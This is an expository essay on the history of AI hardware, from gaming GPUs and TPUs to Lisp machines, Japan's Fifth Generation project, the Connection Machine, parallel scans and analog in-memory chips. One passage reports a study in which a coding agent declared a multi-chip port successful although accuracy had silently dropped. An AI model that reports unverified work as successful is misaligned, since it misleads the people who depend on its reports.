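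Good design can outweigh the advantage of a newer manufacturing process for a while. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) reports that Groq's chips, made with an older 12-nanometre process, often outperform rivals with smaller features. But designers have limited room to keep shortening numbers, because going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings and two more would leave a single bit. Dally still expected about another tenfold gain in efficiency from the combination of number formats, skipping zeros and better data movement. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the overall trend will continue at its past rate, because shorter formats and multi-chip processors may soon bring smaller gains.

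### What would survive another kind of chip

Several of these materials have already been used in more than one transistor design. In the flat transistors of 2007, the gate lay on top of the silicon. From about 2011, chipmakers moved to transistors with a gate on three sides of an upright fin, and from 2022 to stacked sheets surrounded by the gate. All three designs use hafnium-based insulators. Atomic layer deposition became more useful with each change, because it coats vertical and hidden surfaces as evenly as flat ones. Silicon dioxide is no longer the main gate insulator, but it still insulates other parts of the chip.

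Photoresists depend less on the transistor, since they reproduce a pattern whatever the pattern is for. Chemically amplified resists have stayed in use through several changes of light source and all three transistor designs, so metal-oxide resists seem more likely than a new type of computer to displace them. Packaging films also work regardless of what the chip computes.

Photonic processors, which calculate with light, guide it through strips of silicon hundreds of nanometres wide. Manufacturers can print these strips with resists made for light of 248 or 193 nanometres, so EUV resists would lose much of their value if photonic chips replaced transistors entirely. The light would not pass through a hafnium gate, though such gates would remain in any electronic circuits that control the light. Processors that calculate inside their memory would keep more of today's materials, because many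 designs still rely on transistors. Some also use hafnium oxide in the memory cell, since certain forms of it can store a bit without power. Both kinds of processor would have to exchange data with other chips, so they would need packages with copper wiring and an insulator between the layers.

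## Graphics processors and the fit between ideas and hardware

Two chips made with the same materials and process can differ enormously in how fast they train a neural network. Around 2010, AI researchers found that some of the best chips they could buy for training were the graphics processors in video-game players' computers.

### Drawing as matrix multiplication

To draw one frame of a game, a graphics processor (GPU) multiplies the position of every corner of every object by the same small matrix to find where that corner appears on the screen. It then runs the same short calculation for every pixel to find its colour. A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 has about two million pixels, so at 60 frames a second the GPU must calculate about 124 million pixel colours a second. The calculation for one pixel doesn't depend on the result for another, so hundreds of simple arithmetic units can work at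 once.

A layer of a neural network needs the same kind of work as graphics. No unit's sum depends on the sums of the other units in its layer, so a layer of 1,000 units processing 100 examples has 100,000 separate sums, all computed with the same steps. Ordinary processors are poorly suited to this because they use much of the chip for fast memory and for circuits that handle programs full of branches, whereas GPUs use more of it for arithmetic.

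Early GPUs could perform only a fixed set of drawing operations. Around 2001, manufacturers began to let game programmers write small programs, called shaders, for effects such as water and shadow. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used shaders to run a network that found text in images. They stored the weights as one picture and the inputs as another, then had the GPU draw a rectangle over the whole screen. For the pixel in row *i* and column *j*, the shader multiplied row *i* of the weights by column *j* of the inputs and added up the products, so the finished picture was the product of the two matrices. On an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro, a gaming card, this was about 20 times as fast as on an ordinary processor, although the card spent nearly nine-tenths of its time preparing the pictures. Oh and Jung used the card only to run a network that had already been trained.

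Anyone who wanted to copy them had to learn computer graphics first, as *Neural Network Implementation using CUDA and OpenMP* (2008) describes. Nvidia removed this obstacle in 2007 with CUDA, a language similar to C for writing ordinary calculations for its GPUs.

### Training on game cards

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used CUDA to train deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabelled data. Their Nvidia GTX 280 had 240 small cores and trained the networks 12 to 72 times as fast as an ordinary processor. It trained a network with 45 million weights on a million examples in 29 minutes, while the ordinary processor took more than a day. Copying data to and from the card could take longer than the arithmetic, so they kept the weights on the card and sent the examples in large batches. The gains were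 largest for large matrices, and a design with many small ones ran only about ten times as fast.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used the same model of card in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*. They trained plain networks with ordinary backpropagation, which they called an "ancient algorithm", and continually distorted the training images to create new examples, as others had done before. Their largest network had 12 million weights and took 114.5 hours to train. Without the card, which was 40 times as fast as their CPU, training would have taken about six months. The network misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, fewer than any previously published method and half as many as a plain network with a single hidden layer had misread in 2003. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms.

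The 2012 ImageNet contest came eight years after Oh and Jung's experiment and five years after CUDA. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained the winning network for five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards, as they report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so they put half of it on each card and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers. The cards' memory therefore partly determined how the network was wired.

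Without GPUs, training on this scale would have been possible but expensive. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, mentions a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs. Waiting for ordinary processors to improve would not have helped much, because by Coyle and Hampton's figures the cost of computing on them fell only about 3.5-fold between 2010 and 2022, far too little to close a 40-fold gap. Somebody could have designed parallel chips for science or AI instead, but each chip would have been much more expensive without millions of game players to share the development costs. The games market therefore probably brought modern neural networks forward by several years.

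### Chips designed for matrices

Google began using its own tensor processing units (TPUs) in 2015, and Nvidia added matrix units called tensor cores to its GPUs in 2017. The matrix unit in a TPU is a grid of multipliers. Each multiplier holds one weight, multiplies it by an input and adds the product to a running sum. It then passes the input to one neighbour and the sum to another. A 128-by-128 grid does 16,384 multiplications per clock cycle and uses each input 128 times after fetching it once.

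Because the grid has a fixed size, a model's shape affects how much of the grid is in use. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports that many models have attention components 64 numbers wide, but current TPUs are most efficient at widths of 128 or 256. A matrix 64 wide leaves at least half of a 128-wide grid idle, so the paper recommends changing the model.

Matrix units also use shorter numbers. A standard 32-bit number has 24 binary digits of precision, while bfloat16, a 16-bit format that Google developed for AI, has eight. The size of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, so the shorter format needs about a ninth of the circuitry. The loss of precision is severe. For example, bfloat16 rounds 257 to 256. Neural networks tolerate this because each output sums many products whose rounding errors partly cancel, and because the chip keeps the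 running sum in 32 bits.

### The hardware lottery

In Hooker's definition, an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example of an idea that lost is neural networks before GPUs. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by 1989, but ordinary processors were slow at multiplying matrices, and most of the special AI machines of the time were designed for logic programs. Software was also an obstacle, because until the mid-1990s AI students were expected to learn Lisp or Prolog, which suited hand-written rules but were awkward for neural networks.

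Cireşan and colleagues' experiment supports Hooker's argument, because an old method beat newer ones once it ran on a GPU. But the delay had other causes too. The 2012 network learned from far more labelled photographs than earlier networks had, and its units used a simpler function, which in one test cut the number of training steps by a factor of six. It is also unclear whether different hardware could have made neural networks succeed in the 1990s, because no affordable machine of the time, whatever its design, could have handled a network with 60 million weights.

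To show that a losing idea was in fact superior, we would have to separate the amount of work it needs from the speed at which existing chips do that work:

training time = operations needed ÷ (chip's top speed × share of top speed reached)

Suppose one method reaches a given accuracy with 10²¹ operations and runs at 50 percent of the chip's top speed. A second method needs only 3 × 10²⁰ operations but runs at 5 percent, so it takes three times as long. If measurements at several sizes gave this result, there would be a good case for building a chip for the second method. The chip still might not work, because some operations are slow on any known hardware. Strassen's scheme, for example, saves multiplications but loses time moving data.

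Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her most recent example is the capsule network, which Hinton and two colleagues proposed in 2017 to correct weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as trouble with rotated objects. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google reported that capsule networks were difficult to run efficiently on GPUs and TPUs, although they ran reasonably well on ordinary processors. This is evidence that the hardware put capsule networks at a disadvantage, but we can't tell from it whether they would have succeeded otherwise, and Hooker takes no position on that.

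Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind discuss the opposite view in Computer Architecture Today: neural networks won fairly, because the methods that gain most from extra computing power win in the end. Anyone choosing a method today can accept this, because running efficiently is a real advantage. Forecasters still need Hooker's distinction, because an advantage that depends on current chips may disappear when the chips change.

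### Transformers and recurrent networks

*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) calls the transformer "the ultimate winner of the GPU era" because it turns its computation into matrix products. The recurrent networks it displaced read a text one token at a time and update a list of numbers, the state *h*:

*h*ₜ = *f*(*W* *h*ₜ₋₁ + *U* *x*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the current token as a list of numbers, *W* and *U* are weight matrices, and *f* is a simple fixed function. The 1,000th step can't begin until the 999th has finished. If *W* is too large to stay on the chip, the chip has to fetch every weight in *W* again at each step and can use it only once per text in that step.

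Nvidia's H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A 16-bit weight takes two bytes and needs two operations per text, a multiplication and an addition. With 64 texts at once, the chip therefore does 64 operations per byte and reaches only about a fifth of its top speed. A transformer puts all the tokens of a text into one matrix and multiplies them by the weights at once. With 64 texts of 1,000 tokens each, the chip can use each weight 64,000 times per fetch, so memory no longer limits these multiplications.

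In return, the transformer does extra arithmetic because it compares tokens with one another, which takes up to a million comparisons for 1,000 tokens and up to four million for 2,000. Its speed advantage applies only to training and processing input. When it generates text, it normally has to produce one token after another, as a recurrent network does.

The transformer's success was only partly due to hardware. A transformer would have an advantage over a recurrent network on any chip, because it can access any earlier token directly, while a recurrent network has to fit everything it has processed into a state of fixed size.

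Ideas that don't reduce to large matrix products are at a disadvantage on graphics processors, so researchers often rewrite them until they do. Recurrence has partly returned this way. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) uses a form of recurrence in three-quarters of its layers, with an update rule simple enough for a program to process a whole chunk of text at once using matrix products.

Other ideas are harder to rewrite for graphics processors. Engineers can remove most of the weights from some networks with little loss of accuracy, but if the removed weights follow no regular pattern, a matrix unit usually still multiplies the zeros left in their place. Hooker expected chipmakers to fix this because the industry already wanted smaller networks. Nvidia partly did so in 2020 with tensor cores that can skip two of every four weights.

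*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, a method that starts from noise or blanks and refines many words at once. The example is weak because most text diffusion models are transformers and run well on the same chips.

### Moving software between chips

It is easier to measure what is lost by leaving the dominant hardware than to judge the merit of an idea that failed to catch on. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) tested three popular programming libraries for AI on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a Google TPU. They took about 65 functions from each library: the 20 most used and a random sample of others, from common to rare. They adapted the library's own tests to run on a single device and timed each test three times. The table shows the share of functions that failed some or all of their tests.

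| Library | Failed on the GPU | Failed on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

The most-used PyTorch functions did no better on the TPU than the rest. Of the functions that Mince and colleagues could time on both a GPU and a TPU, 81 percent were more than ten times slower on the TPU. Convolution, which is mostly matrix arithmetic, took about 1.5 times as long, while a sorting function took 6,000 times as long.

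These slowdowns are probably larger than real projects would see. The tests were so short that one-time steps, such as preparing a program for the chip, could take up most of the measured time. Those steps take up a much smaller share of a training run that lasts hours or days. Google designed JAX with the TPU's compiler in mind, and 92 percent of the JAX functions ran faster on the TPU than on the GPU. PyTorch did badly on the same chip, so much of the barrier was missing software, which programmers can write without changing the chip.

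Chipmakers have since written much of it. In October 2026 Google and Meta released the code of TorchTPU, which runs PyTorch directly on TPUs (Simpson, *Introducing TorchTPU*, 2026). Google wants developers to have to change only the setting that names the device. Amazon opened a test version of a similar tool for its Trainium chips at about the same time, according to *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (EconoTimes, 2026).

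AI now does part of this work. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (2025) describes a system in which a language model wrote PyTorch operations for Meta's own AI chip, MTIA. The system produced 481 operations that passed all their tests, a success rate of 84.7 percent. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) reports that an automatic compiler handled about 94.5 percent of the operations in ten of Meta's models. Neither figure is directly comparable with those of Mince and colleagues, who included many rarely used functions.

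The best recent evidence on moving whole projects between chips comes from Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026), *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, move ten PyTorch research projects from an Nvidia GPU to a TPU. Eight reproduced the original paper's main result, or matched the GPU run where the original code had missed that result. The median project took the agent less than two hours and cost about $10 in model fees. But 53 of 70 attempts failed, 26 of them without an error message, and people had to step in an average of 2.4 times per project.

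In a separate test, the agent moved one of the projects to four TPU chips. The program ran without error messages and the agent reported success, but accuracy dropped from 86.53 to 84.89 percent. The training program limits the size of the gradient to prevent overly large steps. On the GPU, it applied the limit once, to the gradient of all 32 examples in a batch. On the TPU, each chip applied the limit to the gradient of its own eight examples before the program averaged the results, which probably explains the drop. On a single TPU chip, the project matched the GPU result.

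Better software also made the TPU faster. In another experiment from that project, training took 3.68 hours on the GPU, 2.44 hours on a TPU with Google's older PyTorch software, and 1.98 hours on the same TPU with TorchTPU. The TorchTPU run also cost 25 percent less than the GPU run. The two TPU runs used different versions of PyTorch, which may explain part of the difference between their times.

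Moving a conventional project between GPUs and TPUs has therefore become fairly easy, at least for people who check the results. But the ten projects Sun and colleagues chose all adapt existing pretrained models and had no major expected obstacles. Their results don't show how hard it would be to move a design as unusual as the capsule network, the kind of idea Hooker worries about.

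## Lisp machines, the Fifth Generation project and the Connection Machine

Graphics cards became AI hardware by accident, but in the 1980s companies and governments paid for computers designed for AI. Almost all of these machines were out of production by the mid-1990s. Most AI programs of the time worked with words, facts and rules rather than large tables of numbers. American firms built Lisp machines to run such programs, the Japanese government funded its Fifth Generation project, and a company near Boston built the Connection Machine.

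### What a Lisp machine did in hardware

Lisp, which John McCarthy designed in the late 1950s, was the main language of American AI research. A Lisp programmer doesn't have to say in advance whether a variable will hold a whole number, a fraction or a list, or how long a list will get. This suits exploratory research, but it makes more work for the computer. Before adding two values, the computer has to check that both are numbers and what kind they are. It also has to find memory for new lists and reclaim memory from lists the program no longer uses, a process called garbage collection.

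Researchers at MIT shared a PDP-10 computer, on which a Lisp program could address only 262,144 words of memory. In 1974 Tom Knight began work there on a single-user machine with more memory and with instructions designed for Lisp. According to *Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, a short program for computing factorials took up 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 on Knight's machine. In 1980 members of Knight's laboratory founded two rival companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., to sell such machines.

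*Symbolics Architecture* (Moon, 1987) describes the Symbolics 3600 series of Lisp machines. Each word of memory had 36 bits. For a whole number, 32 bits held the value and two held a tag identifying its type. When a program added two values, the machine added them as whole numbers and checked their types at the same time. If both were whole numbers, it kept the sum. If not, it discarded the sum and did the right kind of addition, or reported an error. An ordinary processor needed extra instructions for these checks. The tags and the other extra bits in each word increased the amount of memory by about 10 percent.

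The tags also showed which words contained the addresses of other objects, which a garbage collector has to know. Moon's *Garbage Collection in a Large Lisp System* describes a collector that worked in small steps, so that programs didn't have to stop for long. It concentrated on recently created objects, because most of these soon fall out of use.

### How much the special hardware gained

Moon compared one of these machines, the 3640, with two ordinary computers, a VAX minicomputer and one with a Motorola 68020 processor, adjusting the figures as if all three took about 200 nanoseconds for a basic step. On a test in Fortran, a language for numerical work, the VAX was 1.8 times as fast as the 3640. On a Lisp test, the 3640 was 2.1 times as fast as the 68020 and either 1.75 or 3.9 times as fast as the VAX, depending on which Lisp compiler the VAX used.

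The ordinary computers ran the Lisp test with their error checks switched off, while the 3640 checked everything, so the comparison understates the 3640's advantage. But changing the compiler on the VAX changed its speed by a factor of 2.2, about the same as the 3640's lead over the Motorola 68020. Moon had also scaled the 68020's result down from its real clock speed of 16 megahertz to 10. Without that adjustment, the 3640's lead shrinks to a factor of about 1.3. Moon warned against taking the figures very seriously.

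Steenkiste and Hennessy (1986), in *LISP on a Reduced-Instruction-Set-Processor*, ran 11 Lisp programs on a simulation of MIPS-X, a simple general-purpose processor, and found that handling tags took about 22 percent of the time. Hardware that eliminated this time would have made the programs 1.28 times as fast (1/0.78). But the programs skipped type checks on lists, and adding those checks increased the running time by 14.6 percent. With the checks included, such hardware would have made the programs about 1.5 times as fast (1.146/0.78).

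Lisp machines had other advantages, such as fast procedure calls, which took about a quarter of the time in the Stanford simulation. But a lead of a factor of 1.5 was small in the 1980s. By Nordhaus's figures, the cost of computing fell by 52 percent a year between 1985 and 1995, so ordinary computers gained that much in little more than half a year. Moon conceded that conventional hardware would always be a couple of years ahead because its market was larger, but he counted on better software to make up for it.

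### The end of the Lisp machine market

*If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) puts the 1986 market for Lisp machines at $200 million. Symbolics had 58 percent of it, Lisp Machines Inc. 13, Texas Instruments 12 and Xerox 9. Much of the demand came from expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules to problems such as diagnosing a disease or configuring a computer. Many of Symbolics' customers were building expert systems with money from the US missile-defence programme.

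By 1988 a Symbolics machine cost between $36,000 and $125,000, while a $14,000 workstation from Sun Microsystems ran Lisp well enough for development. Symbolics' product sales fell from $101.6 million in 1986 to $55.6 million in 1988. Lisp Machines Inc. had filed for bankruptcy in 1987, and Texas Instruments dropped its Lisp machine in 1991. That July, Withington (1991), a Symbolics engineer, wrote in *The Lisp Machine* that rumours of the Lisp machine's death were "greatly exaggerated", but Symbolics filed for bankruptcy 18 months later.

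Graylin and colleagues mostly blame Symbolics' management. The company designed its own monitors and ran its own factory, and the 3600 series came out about a year late. This may explain why Symbolics did badly, but Texas Instruments and Xerox also gave up on Lisp machines, and they were much larger companies with other businesses to support them.

The chips and the low-level code that controlled them were lost, along with most of the value of knowing how to design them. This was a competence-destroying change for the hardware engineers, but Lisp programmers could move to Sun workstations. The Symbolics operating system also outlived the machines. Phillips reports that by 1999 it ran in emulation on an ordinary DEC processor about as fast as it ever had on Symbolics' own chips. A version released in July 2026 runs on current PCs and Macs.

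Garbage collectors that concentrate on young objects are now standard in Java and JavaScript, and they need no special hardware. Python, the usual language of AI research, still labels every object with its type and checks the labels while the program runs. This is slow, but that hardly matters in AI, because a Python command that needs only a few checks can start a matrix multiplication of billions of operations on a graphics processor. AI would have had both techniques without Lisp machines. Garbage collection is about as old as Lisp, and other researchers were developing collectors for young objects on ordinary computers in the early 1980s.

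### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year project to build computers for reasoning with knowledge. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

The Fifth Generation project was based on logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules. Suppose the facts are that Ann is a parent of Ben and Ben is a parent of Cleo. The rule is that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z. To find Ann's grandchildren, the computer matches X with Ann, then finds that Y can be Ben and Z can be Cleo. The engineers measured speed in logical inferences per second, where one inference is roughly one use of a rule. Good systems of the early 1980s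 managed tens of thousands. The project's target was between 100 million and one billion, which the engineers hoped to reach by having many processors work on different parts of a problem at once.

This conflicted with one of the attractions of logic programming. Prolog, the best-known logic language, automatically goes back and tries another rule when the first one fails. That is hard to coordinate across hundreds of processors, so the project switched to KL1, a language in which the computer commits to a rule once that rule passes an initial test. KL1 suited parallel programming well, but programmers had to write the search for alternatives themselves, and many AI programs depend on such searches.

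The project built five models of parallel inference machine, and the fastest reached about 150 million inferences per second, near the bottom of the target range. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor whose 1983 book had warned Americans about the project, evaluated it ten years later with Howard Shrobe, a former Symbolics engineer. They thought highly of the parallel programming system but found the applications were only demonstrations. Commercial computers had also repeatedly overtaken the project's machines.

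Participants tended to judge the project by its engineering. Ueda (2018), who designed the language on which KL1 was based, describes the project's technical goal in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* as developing parallel inference on top of parallel computers. By that standard, the project largely succeeded, but the public had expected much more. According to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, foreign reports often described a ten-year march towards machines that would translate languages and reason almost like people. In a New York Times caption quoted by San José State University, Kazuhiro Fuchi, the head of the project, recalled that critics had called it "too reckless" ten years earlier. By 1992 they were complaining that it had not achieved its grand goals.

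The special processors had no successors. KubeDojo reports that the project gave its software away and that a follow-on project moved KL1 to ordinary Unix computers from 1993. KL1 has had little influence on AI since then. The project may have affected AI more through the fear it caused abroad. Phillips credits Feigenbaum's book with directing money into American AI research, and Britain started its own programme in response in 1983.

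### The Connection Machine

Danny Hillis designed the Connection Machine as a doctoral student at MIT and co-founded Thinking Machines in 1983 to build it. He wanted to search large networks of knowledge quickly by giving each concept its own small processor. For example, the machine would find all the grey mammals by having the processors for "grey" and "mammal" send signals along their links, and every processor that received both would signal a match.

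The first Connection Machine, from 1986, had up to 65,536 processors, each of which handled one bit at a time and had 4,096 bits of memory. A separate computer, often a VAX or a Symbolics machine, broadcast each instruction to all of them at once. *Data Parallel Algorithms* (Hillis and Steele, 1986) explains that earlier machines of this kind let processors communicate only in fixed patterns, such as a grid. In the Connection Machine, any processor could send a message to any other.

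Scientists became the Connection Machine's main users. Simulating air or water means doing the same calculation at many points, which suits a machine that gives every processor the same instruction. Thinking Machines added chips for floating-point arithmetic to the second model in 1987. For the CM-5 of 1991, it replaced the one-bit processors with the type used in Sun workstations and added extra arithmetic units. A CM-5 at Los Alamos was the fastest computer in the world in 1993, but the company filed for bankruptcy the following year.

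The Connection Machine's style of programming outlasted its one-bit processors and the network between them. Programmers wrote instructions as if every item of data had its own processor. If a program needed 65,536 processors and the machine had 16,384, each one did the work of four, so the program took four times as long. Programs for today's graphics processors work in much the same way. The programmer writes a calculation for one item, and the system distributes thousands or millions of copies over however many arithmetic units the chip has.

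### The parallel prefix sum

Hillis and Steele also explained how to compute running totals in parallel, an operation called a prefix sum or scan. Their method needs only three steps for eight numbers, even though each total depends on the one before. In the first step, each processor adds the value one place to its left to its own value. In the second step it adds the value two places to its left, and in the third the value four places to its left. Processors with nothing that far to their left keep their value.

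| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| After step 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| After step 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 |
| After step 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 36 |

After step 1, each processor has the sum of up to two neighbouring numbers, after step 2 of up to four, and after step 3 of up to eight. Doubling the length of the list adds only one step, so 65,536 numbers take 16 steps. The method does more additions in total than a single processor would, with 17 instead of seven for eight numbers and about 15 times as many for 65,536. This didn't matter on the Connection Machine, because the additional processors would otherwise have been idle.

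The same steps work for any associative operation, meaning one where (*a* · *b*) · *c* equals *a* · (*b* · *c*). Examples are multiplication, taking the maximum, and matrix multiplication, as long as the program keeps the matrices in order.

Hillis and Steele stated that most of their algorithms were not new. *Parallel prefix computation* (Ladner and Fischer, 1980) had already treated the problem, and Peter Kogge and Harold Stone had published a very similar pattern in 1973. The algorithm would therefore still exist without the Connection Machine, though fewer programmers might have known how to use it. They could use it to sort numbers, for example. To sort by a single binary digit, a program marks every number whose digit is 0 with a 1, and a scan of these marks gives each such number its new position. Repeating this for every digit sorts the list.

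In 2005 Daniel Horn adapted the 1986 method to graphics processors, and Georgia Tech (2024) still teaches it. A graphics processor usually has far more numbers to add than arithmetic units, so the method's extra additions slow the calculation down. Programmers therefore tend to use the method within small groups, often of 32 numbers, and combine the groups in ways that need fewer additions.

### Scans in language models

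Scans became useful in language models because they can speed up some recurrent networks. An ordinary recurrent network applies a function *f* at every step, which prevents it from combining steps in advance. State-space models, a newer kind of recurrent network, leave this function out. In a simple version, each number *h* in the state changes by the rule

*h*ₜ = *a*ₜ *h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ

where *a*ₜ determines how much of the old value to keep and *b*ₜ is what the current token adds. Carrying out step 1 and then step 2 gives

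*h*₂ = *a*₂(*a*₁*h*₀ + *b*₁) + *b*₂ = (*a*₂*a*₁)*h*₀ + (*a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂)

This has the same form as a single step, so the pairs (*a*₁, *b*₁) and (*a*₂, *b*₂) combine into the pair (*a*₂*a*₁, *a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂). This operation is associative, so a scan can apply it.

Suppose the state starts at 0, *a* is always 0.5, and four tokens add 1, 2, 3 and 4. Working in order gives states of 1, 2.5, 4.25 and 6.125. A scan starts with the pairs (0.5, 1), (0.5, 2), (0.5, 3) and (0.5, 4). In step 1, each pair after the first combines with the one before it, giving (0.5, 1), (0.25, 2.5), (0.25, 4) and (0.25, 5.5). In step 2, the third pair combines with the first and the fourth with the second, giving (0.125, 4.25) and (0.0625, 6.125). The second number in each pair is now the state for that token, after two steps instead of four. A text of 1,024 tokens would take ten steps.

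In 2023, 37 years after Hillis and Steele's paper, Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, a state-space model that used a scan designed for graphics processors. Few people in AI had wanted recurrent networks without the function *f*, and they needed a reason to look for an alternative to the transformer, so the delay had little to do with the algorithm.

Even here, matrix multiplication has partly replaced the scan. Mamba-2, from 2024, splits a text into chunks, does most of the computation within each chunk as matrix products, and uses a scan only to pass the state from one chunk to the next. It does more arithmetic but runs faster because it can use the chip's matrix units. IBM's Granite 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 combine Mamba-2 layers with transformer layers.

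### Faster chips or a failed approach

The two common explanations for the end of these machines are that general-purpose chips improved faster, or that the symbolic approach to AI stalled and demand for special hardware fell as a result. Chips can't be the whole explanation, because symbolic AI didn't flourish on ordinary computers either. Phillips writes that very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s went into use, and that forecasts made in 1986 put the 1990 AI market at between $2 billion and $12 billion, while revenue was around $400 million. The US military's research agency also cut its AI funding in the late 1980s, which hurt software firms as well as hardware makers.

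This evidence is imperfect because the hardware contributed to the software's problems. Companies struggled to connect expert systems written in Lisp to their existing databases, and programmers who could do it were scarce and expensive. Firms that switched early to standard languages did better. But even on cheaper computers, expert systems still needed experts to write and customise large numbers of rules.

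The failure of symbolic AI doesn't fully explain the decline of these machines. Scientists were buying the Connection Machine, yet Thinking Machines replaced its own one-bit processors with standard ones and still went bankrupt. The Fifth Generation machines didn't depend on customers, since the government paid for them, but commercial computers overtook them anyway. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, thought Symbolics would have run into serious trouble even if the AI industry hadn't crashed.

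Symbolics' accounts also suggest that the hardware was the problem. While its product sales fell by 45 percent between 1986 and 1988, its revenue from services doubled to $25.5 million. Customers were still paying for training and consulting, so many had apparently stopped buying the machines without giving up on Lisp. Most likely, cheaper chips would have ended all three lines of hardware on their own, and the failure of the AI approach explains why so little of the software flourished elsewhere.

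Graphics processors are also special-purpose chips, but they succeeded. They had a much larger market and a much larger lead over ordinary processors, around 40-fold in the neural-network experiments of 2010. The hardware lottery therefore depends partly on how fast ordinary chips are improving when a specialised one appears. The table shows how long ordinary processors would take to catch up with a specialised chip that never improved, using Nordhaus's rate of improvement for 1985 to 1995 and Coyle and Hampton's for 2010 to 2022.

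| Initial advantage | At the 1985–1995 rate | At the 2010–2022 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (perfect tag hardware for Lisp) | 7 months | 4 years |
| 40-fold (graphics processors in 2010) | 5 years | 35 years |

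## Analog and brain-inspired hardware

Today's analog and brain-inspired computers have to compete with graphics processors, which already suit neural networks well, whereas the special AI computers of the 1980s competed with general-purpose chips. Some of the new machines calculate with electric currents or light, and others are digital but exchange signals somewhat as neurons do. Nobody runs a leading AI model on any of them, but researchers can already use the prototypes to test which of AI's assets would survive a change of hardware paradigm.

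The main argument for these machines is energy efficiency. According to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), fetching data from a separate memory chip takes roughly a hundred times as much energy as an operation on the processor.

### Multiplying inside the memory

In-memory computing avoids much of this traffic by computing where the weights are stored. Each memory cell acts as a resistor, and its conductance (how easily current passes through it) represents a weight. A voltage on a row of cells represents an input. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is the voltage times the conductance, so each cell multiplies an input by a weight. The currents from all the cells in a column add up in a shared wire.

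Take four cells with these conductances, in millionths of a siemens:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 10 | 30 |
| Row 2 | 20 | 5 |

With 0.2 volts on row 1 and 0.1 volts on row 2, the currents in millionths of an ampere are:

- Column 1: 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 4
- Column 2: 0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.5

The array does all four multiplications and both additions at once. A second pair of voltages would give the other half of a 2×2 matrix product.

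Real cells never have exactly the intended conductance. If the first cell is 5 percent too high, at 10.5, column 1 gives 4.1 instead of 4, an error of 2.5 percent. If the cell below it is also 5 percent too low, at 19, the two errors cancel and the result is 4. In a sum of 1,000 equal products with independent 5 percent errors, most of the error cancels, and the total is typically off by about 0.16 percent.

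Negative weights make the problem worse. A conductance can't be negative, so chips represent a signed weight with two cells and subtract one column's current from the other's. In the example, column 2 minus column 1 should be 2.5. If every cell in column 2 is 5 percent too high and every cell in column 1 is 5 percent too low, the currents are 6.825 and 3.8, and the difference is 3.025, which is 21 percent too high.

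The best measured example so far is a chip from IBM and the memory maker Micron, described in *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026). It stores weights in flash memory, the kind used in memory cards, by setting each cell to one of 16 conductances. The typical error in its outputs was 4.1 percent of the largest intended output, slightly less than a digital chip would have with 3-bit weights. The team loaded an image-recognition network with 11 million weights onto the chip and ran the remaining operations in ordinary software. The network labelled 95.96 percent of pictures correctly on a test with ten categories, compared with 96.39 percent for the all-software version. With 100 categories the gap was larger, at 76.57 percent compared with 79.8 percent.

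Narayanan and colleagues fitted 4.8 million weights into a square millimetre, over 70 times as many as a 2023 IBM chip. But their array does only about 1.5 times as many operations per joule as Nvidia's H100 running at full speed with 8-bit numbers (about 4.2 trillion against 2.8 trillion). The H100 is far less efficient when it generates text for a single user, so the practical advantage could be larger. Much of the array's overhead comes from turning currents back into digital numbers. The flash cells occupy about 0.25 square millimetres, while the converters and other conventional circuits occupy about 5.

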